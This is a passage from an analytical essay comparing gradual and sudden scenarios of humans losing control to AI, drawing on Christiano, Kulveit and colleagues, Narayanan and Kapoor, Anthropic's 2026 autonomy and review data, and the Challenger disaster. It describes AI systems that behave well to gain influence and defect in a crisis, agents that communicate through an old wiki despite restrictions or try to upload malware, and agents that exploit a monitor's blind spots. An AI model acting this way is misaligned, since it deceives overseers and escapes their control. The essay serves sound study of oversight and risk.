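In both accounts, many people lose things and very few get any of them back. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this his main complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that both accounts include only reinforcing feedback, where each change makes the next more likely and nothing counteracts it.

Real societies push back in several ways, he says. People act on their beliefs about a technology, right or wrong, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. They also organise, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Campaigners against AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on its use. People who feel they are losing a freedom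 often want it more strongly, which psychologists call reactance. Countries also differ, so the European Union's labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party's grip on companies and America's lighter rules could lead to different results, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global.

Jedlička also expects some people to defend AI because they work for AI companies or have become attached to AI companions, which could lead to conflict between organised blocs. He coins the term "social singularity" for the moment when people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before that AI arrives.

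His charge is slightly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution at some length, but they expect all of them to weaken as companies and governments need people less. Kasirzadeh includes public resistance and allows for temporary recoveries, but in her account of surveillance, citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and democracy ends up weaker. People never win in either account, and neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues give a good reason why they couldn't.

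The historical cases are inconclusive. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička admits that the direct impact of their revolts was often short-lived. He also concedes that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that societies which escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky. But protests don't need to stop a technology to change what happens afterwards. For gradual disempowerment, the important question is whether people win lasting rights while they still have bargaining power. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, so workers could win a great deal if layoffs provoke a backlash while companies still depend on most of their staff. Jedlička notes that the threatened workers are now often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. If the backlash comes after companies have stopped needing these workers, it has to rely on votes or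 violence.

National differences help only if cautious countries can stay cautious. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies will be the ones where people have the least influence. This argument also depends on how much countries lose to competitors by holding back. A country could accept falling slightly behind its neighbours, but not becoming unable to defend itself.

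### Wouldn't an honest AI warn us?

The most serious objection is that people wouldn't drift into a future they hate if developers learned to make AI do what its users intend, reliably and at little extra cost. People would ask their AI what was going to happen and what to do about it, and it would help, perhaps by working out new ways for companies or governments to agree on limits. Several commenters made versions of this argument in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One of them doubted that the failure was plausible at all under those conditions.

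A related argument is that people with loyal AI could copy whatever worked for a disloyal one. Suppose a misaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of them to gaining long-term influence, while humans devote a tenth of theirs. The AI might end up with around 10% of the influence, which is bad but leaves humans with the other 90%. The argument depends on people taking good advice, and the commenter who raised it accepted that if only 1% of them did, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold.

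One reply is that people don't always want what is good for them. A commenter called this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. If a man wants to keep his income, his AI companion and his habit of ignoring politics, an AI that helps him with all three is doing what he wants, even if he is horrified thirty years later. If developers instead built an AI that pressed him to think harder, it would be steering him, and whether he was still in control would depend on how well they had chosen the direction.

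It also matters who the AI works for, and the most powerful systems will probably belong to companies and governments. An insurer's AI could loyally warn the insurer about fraud, lawsuits and competitors but never help customers organise against automated insurers. Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions.

A warning also doesn't remove the pressure that caused the problem. The managers of the two freight companies may both know where they are heading, but the knowledge won't help unless each can trust the other to stop. This reply is weakened by the fact that AI could make agreements easier to negotiate and check, and the objection already assumes that people would ask it to.

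I think the objection seriously weakens the most extreme version of the story, in which every human loses power, including the owners of AI companies. Rich people with honest advisers would have the means and the motive to stop it. One critic asked how the shareholders had lost their purchasing power, and why no politician could win by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. He asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, that ends with AI in charge rather than a few powerful humans. The replies didn't supply one. A co-author of the paper answered that the critic's assumptions about AI rights would probably be the first to fail. That would help explain how shareholders lose power, since AI systems that could own property could keep profits that now go to shareholders. The co-author also admitted that the paper doesn't say much about how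 gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover, but thought that gradual disempowerment would make a takeover more likely.

The objection is much less reassuring for everyone else. If loyal AI lets a few thousand owners and officials run a country without the rest of the population, most people are as powerless as Kulveit and colleagues fear, only with human rulers. Another commenter put the chance of "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy at about 40%, a personal guess that combines outcomes the critics want to separate. Part of the dispute is about what counts as existential. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts that there is a problem but denies that it is existential by itself, arguing that humanity's potential would technically survive even if one billionaire took over and killed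 almost everyone who disagreed with him.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and warns that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because AI that governed better than people do might increase our effective control over events. Davidson also says that because the process is gradual, people will understand it much better once it has begun, and can use powerful AI to respond. He would therefore leave most of the work for later and concentrate on AI takeovers and coups, where a late response may be useless. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026) say people should prepare now. Davidson is right that the evidence will improve, but Kulveit and colleagues predict that the ability to act on it will decline at the same time. His advice is good only if the evidence improves before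 that ability declines.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody knows how fast either of these things is changing. Kulveit and colleagues' open research questions include the thresholds beyond which people's influence is critically compromised and how to tell useful help from harmful replacement. They would like to track AI's share of GDP, separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. Kasirzadeh says setting the critical thresholds is beyond the scope of her paper, and researchers still need to model the feedback and check the models against historical data and experiments. Jedlička, who expects the opposite, doesn't say how strong a backlash would have to be either.

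The general mechanism is plausible, and parts of it, such as lobbying by rich industries, are familiar. But there is no good support for claims about how much institutions depend on human work for their good behaviour, how much oversight costs a company, or whether losses in one system spread faster than people can repair them. The size of these effects determines whether the result is a permanent loss of control or a difficult few decades followed by new laws.

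Boudreaux suggests watching how often humans override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. These measures are easier to collect than AI's share of GDP, but they can be ambiguous. If a hospital's doctors overrode the system in 20% of cases one year and 2% five years later, they might have stopped checking, or the system might have become better than they were. To find out, someone would have to give the doctors some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many they caught.

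## Views that combine or reject the two

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, one of the warnings that Kulveit and colleagues drew on, allows for both slow erosion and a sudden break. Christiano expects human influence to fade over a long period in which AI seems to be working, and he thinks a sudden breakdown that people can no longer repair could follow. He thinks failure probably won't look like the stereotyped catastrophe, in which a malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity.

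### Getting what you measure

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that persuade him. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly tell whether it worked. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to help far more with goals that are easy to measure.

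Suppose a police department wants less crime but measures reported crime. At first an AI system might reduce the reports mostly by helping officers prevent burglaries. Later, the easiest way to reduce them further might be to discourage complaints, hide the department's failures, or make people feel safer than they are. Officials would notice and choose a better measure or ban the trick, and Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. Eventually the system gets too complicated for people to design the fixes, so they use AI for that too and judge the result by another measure.

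Christiano expects the same elsewhere. Companies would make profits by manipulating customers, and shareholders would hire advisers who persuade them that their money is changing the world. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but they would also be getting richer, and the harm would look much like ordinary lobbying. Any country that slowed down would fall behind. He thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

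### Why a break might follow

Up to this point, the story is close to gradual disempowerment. Christiano then adds AI systems that want influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and such a system would perform well to get more responsibility. Its score would therefore look the same as that of a system that simply wanted to do the job.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. It could happen often, because many different goals would make influence useful, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But developers modify models gradually, so a model might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every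 time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice would teach influence-seeking systems to seem nice. Catching them requires an inspector who can reason better than they can. If they are more sophisticated than people, the inspector has to be an AI too, and it may also seek influence.

So for years these systems would do useful work and occasionally fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People would understand the danger in general but find it hard to measure and expensive to fix, so they might wait for a clear warning. Christiano points out that if people were good at catching small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one.

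The break comes once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, which he calls a correlated automation failure. He thinks such a failure would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems malfunction because conditions are unlike anything in their training, which worsens the crisis and puts more systems in unfamiliar conditions. The influence-seekers earned influence by behaving well while institutions were working, but once a collapse looks likely, they gain more by misbehaving to grab what will be left. They could do this without a joint plan, like depositors in a bank run.

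He also describes a version without destruction, in which a military leader gives an order and the automated forces ignore it. The leader panics and orders a strong response, but that order goes through the same systems.

The slow failure makes both endings possible. The order would have worked when human soldiers received it, and no one decided that it should stop working. The leader still has formal authority, and he learns that it no longer works only when he tries to use it. People have also spent years learning to judge these systems by measurable results, which influence-seeking systems are good at producing. Christiano says there is no clear line between a system whose target has stopped matching what people want and one that was never really pursuing the target, so even a suspicious official would struggle to tell them apart.

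The break would be permanent largely because of the influence-seekers. Without them, a correlated failure would still be a terrible disaster, but people could rebuild afterwards without powerful systems working against them. The essay also assumes that AI spreads widely before it becomes overwhelmingly capable. Christiano says that with fast enough progress, the same problems would occur inside an AI lab, and his expectations would look more like the stereotype. He seems to take fast progress seriously now. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Christiano went on the *Dwarkesh Patel* podcast in late 2026 to warn about superintelligent AI researchers, which Zvi thinks might arrive within a year if trends continue.

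### A vote that comes too late

Part of Christiano's argument doesn't require misaligned AI. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he imagined people delegating all their work to 100 billion AI workers and gave two reasons why they couldn't take the work back. People would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them. The first reason could be enough by itself, at least for a time.

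Suppose a distributor supplies 400 grocery shops, and its 50 planners decide what each lorry carries. It buys an AI system that plans better than they do. In the first year the planners check the system's plans. When some planners leave, the company doesn't replace them, because the others have little to do. In the third year it cancels the licence for its old planning software to save £200,000, and its suppliers move to contracts that assume a new order every hour. By the fifth year only four planners remain, and none has planned a full day since the second year.

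Then the system starts placing orders that nobody can explain. The directors look at the evidence and vote 8–1 to switch it off. The switch works, but by the third day half the shops have run out of milk and bread, and on the fourth the directors vote unanimously to turn the system back on.

The directors had good information, a free choice and the power to carry it out, but they could not accept the result. In the combined view, small choices determine which options will exist when someone has to make a large one. The 8–1 vote was a discrete decision, but the company had already lost most of what was at stake over the previous five years, through choices about vacancies and software licences. *AI 2027* partly fits this view, since its committee votes only after the company has handed over a great deal to its AI systems.

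Switching off is a real option only if the company can last without the system for longer than it takes to replace it. This distributor can last about three days and might need six months to hire and train new planners. If a competitor could lend it 30 planners by the next morning, it could carry out its vote to switch off. The loss of skill in one company therefore doesn't matter much until other companies have made the same savings. They probably would, because keeping a dozen planners in practice costs money every year and appears to bring no benefit until they are needed.

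However, the distributor isn't stuck forever, because the directors could leave the system running for a year while they train planners, and then switch it off. Dependence by itself causes a delay. The loss becomes permanent only if something prevents people from rebuilding their skills, such as a crisis that leaves no time or AI that doesn't want them to rebuild. In the 2021 interview, Christiano stressed the second possibility. He said almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, meaning the AI workers, wouldn't want humans to reverse the change.

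### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both views. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They expect AI to follow the same course and don't think keeping control of it will require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

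Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from what people use it for. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt the product, and organisations have to change how they work, and each step takes time. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals that tried a newer tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, found that it missed two thirds of cases. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

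Slow adoption matters for control because it gives people many chances to intervene. Those who fear superintelligence mostly assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they try to give them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from becoming powerful. Engineers already know how to give software only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and halt it automatically when it crosses a limit. New curbs on trading, including circuit breakers, followed the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

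Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that a company which makes a human approve every decision will lose to less careful competitors, unless the human approves decisions without really checking them. But they think other kinds of oversight are cheap enough for companies to use and stay competitive. They expect companies not to hand over too much control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and regulators can make companies pay for mistakes that would otherwise fall on others. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and did well, while Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit.

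Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample to their own view. They say companies there underemphasised safety, competition made things worse, and regulators were slow. When a car crashes, everyone can see whose car it was, but researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms do to society. This difficulty in tracing harm is the most serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view as an answer to gradual loss of control. Correction works when a harm is visible and someone can trace it to a cause, and both Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues describe harms that are neither visible nor traceable. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about such harms, including inequality, surveillance and weakened democracy, but think they are unlikely to be existential.

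They also leave out military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures. That is reasonable in one essay, but the erosion argument and Christiano's example of an ignored order are both most worrying when applied to armies.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, raises another objection. It accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is strongest for AI companies. Hospitals may take decades to trust a new tool, but AI developers reportedly already use AI to write most of their new code. If loss of control could begin inside a developer, slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent it.

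Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI which improves its own design still can't remove limits that lie outside it, such as laws and the need for real-world experiments. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build better versions of themselves. They also doubt that there is a sensible middle position between their view and that of *AI 2027*, and expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale". The distributor example suggests there is one, since it takes five years and involves no superintelligence, but still ends with people who can't switch off a system they distrust.

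Their later replies rely more on institutions than on slow adoption. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they say that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so safety from misuse depends on how well society can defend itself and recover. They want stronger defences in hospitals, schools and power grids. They also admit that the American government has done little of this and is bad at policies that need many agencies to cooperate. This admission weakens the prediction that people will correct mistakes in time.

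### What each view predicts

| View | What it predicts that the others don't | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A few decisions | Humans can still stop AI until a few people make a wrong choice | Shutdown becomes impossible without anyone having faced such a choice |
| Gradual erosion | People lose influence even though AI systems work as intended and no crisis occurs | People win back lasting influence after AI has replaced most of their work |
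| Combined | Shutdown stays legal and technically possible, but fails when someone finally tries it | Organisations that rely heavily on AI can still work without it |
| Normal technology | Failures lead to tighter limits on AI, and more jobs consist of supervising it | AI spreads quickly through high-stakes work, and similar failures recur on a larger scale |

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion bears directly on Christiano's argument, because his slow failure requires AI that manipulates people better than they can reason. Narayanan and Kapoor's own view depends on people noticing mistakes, and people will be worse at that if the prediction is wrong.

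A long record of small failures that people caught and fixed is weaker evidence than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict it and so does Christiano, for the years before the break. The incidents of 2026 fit both views. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe their position as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. They note that details of several other incidents had surfaced in the weeks after the main reports on the Hugging Face break-in. In one, OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and in another they tried to upload malicious software to a public repository. It is encouraging that people found these incidents, but a system that depends on people noticing mistakes needs them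 to do so early.

Shutdown drills would be a better test of the two views. A port that relied on AI could work without it for one day a year and publish how many ships it unloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the number to stay about the same, because companies and regulators would insist on a working fallback. On the combined view, the number would fall year after year, even if the AI never made a serious mistake.

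## How much authority has already been handed to AI systems

The measurements that companies and researchers published in 2026 cover how often people approve an agent's actions, how much code agents write, and who reads that code before it is used. They are a less direct measure of how much people depend on AI systems than shutdown drills would be. Most concern software, because programmers were the first to let agents act for them on a large scale. Many come from Anthropic, which sells the system it measures.

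### What users do as they gain experience

Claude Code is an agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026 it asked the user to approve each action unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns (the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping) to around 9%.

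Someone who expects drift would say that people stop checking a tool once they get used to it usually working. Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work while they watch and stepping in when something goes wrong. This could be better supervision, because they save their attention for the moments that need it.

The interruptions are fairly weak evidence for that. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and even they leave more than nine turns in ten alone. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. It's unclear how many prevented harm. People who reach 750 sessions are enthusiasts, and those who disliked working this way have probably left by then,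 so some of the change may come from who remains.

The longest stretches of independent work grew too. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause and that people were also giving the agent more freedom. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as many new users arrived.

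On the interface for other companies, Claude classified 73% of agents' actions as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible. The researchers checked some cases by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share with human involvement is probably below 73%. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for trivial ones (87%).

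Experienced users skip approval in 40% of their sessions. This is a good example of incremental drift, because nobody decided on that overall rate. It resulted from individual users changing a setting for their own convenience.

### A company changes the default

In August 2026, Anthropic decided to give its coding agent more authority. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans would stop asking the user to approve each action. An automated classifier would check every action instead and block those that looked irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent would go back to asking the user.

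By the company's figures, many users had already given up manual checks, and users approved 97% of permission prompts. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These rules were often broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

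So a discrete decision followed the drift and was partly a response to it. By then, Anthropic was comparing an automated check with a prompt that most people clicked through. It never had to decide whether to take human approval away from users who read every prompt, which would have been a much harder choice.

The decision is easy to reverse. A user can return to manual approval with a keystroke, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But the new default applies to people who never touched the old setting, so they now delegate more without changing their habits. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a separate Anthropic analysis. On 22 October, the company said it would extend the same default to most of its other Claude apps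 the following week.

### Supervising a system that is nearly always right

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less carefully because it is usually right. An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are complacent, because a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 97% of commands were harmless.

Anthropic ran a coding study that tested whether people review permission prompts carefully or approve them out of habit. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only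 about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This experiment has several weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported a change to its product. But the gap is so large that it would probably remain after some correction for these problems. If real users were four times as careful as these testers, they would still approve nearly half of the dangerous commands.

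Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different kinds of work.

People review some AI decisions more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Programmers are likely to have opinions about a plan, while permission prompts mostly concern routine commands and can number in the hundreds per day. This gives some support to the more hopeful reading of the autonomy study, since people who stop approving every command could spend that attention on questions where their judgement matters. It also suggests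 that a law requiring a human to approve every action could produce many approvals with very little supervision.

These results don't show that people should leave all the checking to the classifier. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that it missed, so having a person check after it would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. But a single classifier has the same blind spots in every session, while careless people make different mistakes from one another. If an agent found a blind spot, it could use it everywhere at once, which is closer to the correlated failure that Christiano worries about than a thousand people clicking too fast.

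### Strain on human review

Programmers normally submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024, before most of them used AI, to April 2026, when AI tools wrote about 90% of pull requests. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

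The company reached its target after ten months, but the order itself had little direct effect. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months to estimate what would have happened anyway. Output rose by only about 10% at the date of the order. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with use. A single decision started the process by setting off a wave of adoption, but most of the increase in output came from individual use.

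Nobody set a target for review. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| Share of pull requests with | Start of the study | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
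| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The researchers connect this with older research on automation, including work by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, which warns that people come to rely too much on systems they can't keep up with. Late in the period, the company decided to let some pull requests go through AI review and automatic approval, but AI review had overtaken human review long before that.

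The evidence on quality is less worrying. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as other work by the same author in the same month, and they spent about 20% longer in review, so reviewers weren't just approving them without scrutiny. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out problems that emerge more slowly, such as code that is harder to maintain. They also studied a single, enthusiastic company with unlimited AI budgets, and they think its productivity gain is close to the most that others should expect.

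In public code, the loss of review may be quite concentrated. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examines pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. For "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, so part of the difference between them and other contributors predates the technology.

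If only a few people cause the gap, a rule for them could close much of it. That would be harder if everyone had become slightly careless. But such rules may not exist. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that guidelines for AI agents were scarce and that projects closed, without explicit review, most pull requests that a person had written with AI. About two thirds of those came from people who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects approved these outsiders' AI-assisted work faster, and with less scrutiny, than similar work by core members. Outsiders who worked without AI usually waited longer.

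### Inside a frontier developer

Internal deployment matters most for the fear that control could be lost inside an AI company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reach production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company calls it conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experiments.

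This measures who writes the code, which is weak evidence of how much authority AI has. An engineer who tells Claude exactly what to write and reads every line has delegated only the typing. How closely people still read the code matters more, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes. Anthropic's own test found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that human reviewers missed and that led to past incidents on its website.

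Anthropic's index of AI-led research comes closer to measuring authority. It uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September 2026 that work at AL4 made up 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

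The increase is striking, but it depends on ratings that Anthropic's own models assigned using Slack messages and other internal records. A model might mistake a confident summary of a task for evidence that AI had led it, or miss a conversation in which a researcher changed the plan. A bias like that would distort the level more than the trend, unless staff also changed how they recorded their work over those six months. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to what employees have, which may eventually let them check the ratings.

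Staff give a lower figure when asked directly. In a late 2025 survey by Anthropic, most employees said they used Claude in about 60% of their work but could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. The two results may not conflict, because AL4 still includes a supervisor and the survey came before the increase. Surveys like this are unreliable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

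Probably no one at Anthropic chose 26%, since the company had to search its own records to learn the number. But managers did choose how to monitor the agents, about 30,000 of which were at work at any one time in August. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A slower system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Whether 50 is enough depends on how good the automated filters are, which reviewers can't judge from those cases alone.

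### How easily people could take it back

The best evidence against the gradual drift view is that people can still withdraw most of these permissions. Anthropic could restore the old default in a day, and the software company could require human review of every pull request tomorrow.

The second change would be expensive. Reviewers would have to comment on nearly twice as many pull requests as they do now to reach 39% again at the volume of April 2026. The company could hire more reviewers, or it could merge fewer changes and give up some of the output it had asked for, so it hasn't lost control in any strict sense. But its reviewers already have twice their old load, and restoring the old rate of review gets harder every month that output grows faster than the number of people who can read it.

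Withdrawing an AI system's permission also helps only if people still understand the work they are taking back. One Anthropic employee, in a comment the company published, described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

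## Normalization of deviance: how standards loosen when nothing goes wrong

Reviewers who face too much code check less of it, but standards can also loosen among people who check carefully. They can examine a problem closely, argue about it, write down their conclusions and still accept something they would once have refused. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people inside an organisation come to see as normal what outsiders would see as a clear breach of its rules.

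Vaughan developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. The case is useful here because it involved both years of drift and a decision, made in a single evening, about whether to launch.

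### A seal that hot gas should never have reached

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift each shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, much less burn them.

In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure, and the joint bent open instead of closing as designed. Thiokol doubted that this would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He also wrote a memo, which his branch chief signed, warning of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". NASA later tightened the fit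 with larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic joint.

The shuttle began flying in 1981. Ships normally recovered the boosters from the sea after a launch, so engineers could take the joints apart and inspect the rings.

| Flight | What the inspection found | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
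| 41-B, February 1984 | Primary rings in both boosters had burned | Thiokol calculated that erosion couldn't exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| 51-C, January 1985 | In the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, hot gas got past primary rings and heated a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| 51-B, April 1985 | One primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the secondary ring behind it eroded too | Marshall blamed a weak leak test, placed a formal constraint on launches and waived it for each later flight |

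The calculation after 41-B changed the standard. Originally, any burning meant that the joint wasn't working as designed. Now burning of less than 0.090 inches meant that it was working as predicted, even though the worst predicted damage was only about 5% below the tested limit.

Then the erosion on 51-B reached nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that this should have cast doubt on the calculation for the other joints as well. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, replied that the ring had never been able to seal and that a leak test at higher pressure would have caught the problem. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and jets of hot gas got through. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with ring problems there rose from 12% to 56% and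 then to 88%. Witnesses from both NASA and Thiokol said they had known the test could contribute to erosion.

The backup ring had a similar history. In December 1982 Marshall formally stopped counting it as a reliable backup, because tests showed that it might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA's rules required a backup, so a senior official signed a waiver a few days before the next launch. Managers still assumed that the second ring would usually work. The top-level review in February 1985 accepted the damage from 51-C partly because of "redundancy", even though the joint officially no longer had a reliable backup.

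The constraint that followed 51-B should have worked as a tripwire, an observation agreed in advance that triggers a set response. Formally, a serious problem blocked launches until someone fixed it or had good reason to think it wouldn't recur on the next flight. Mulloy imposed the constraint and then waived it six times in a row before Challenger. He took it to mean he had to show at each review that the damage was within past experience. But every shuttle that returned with damage added to that experience. When a commissioner suggested that his criteria for flying had loosened as the damage grew, Mulloy agreed that this had happened after 51-B.

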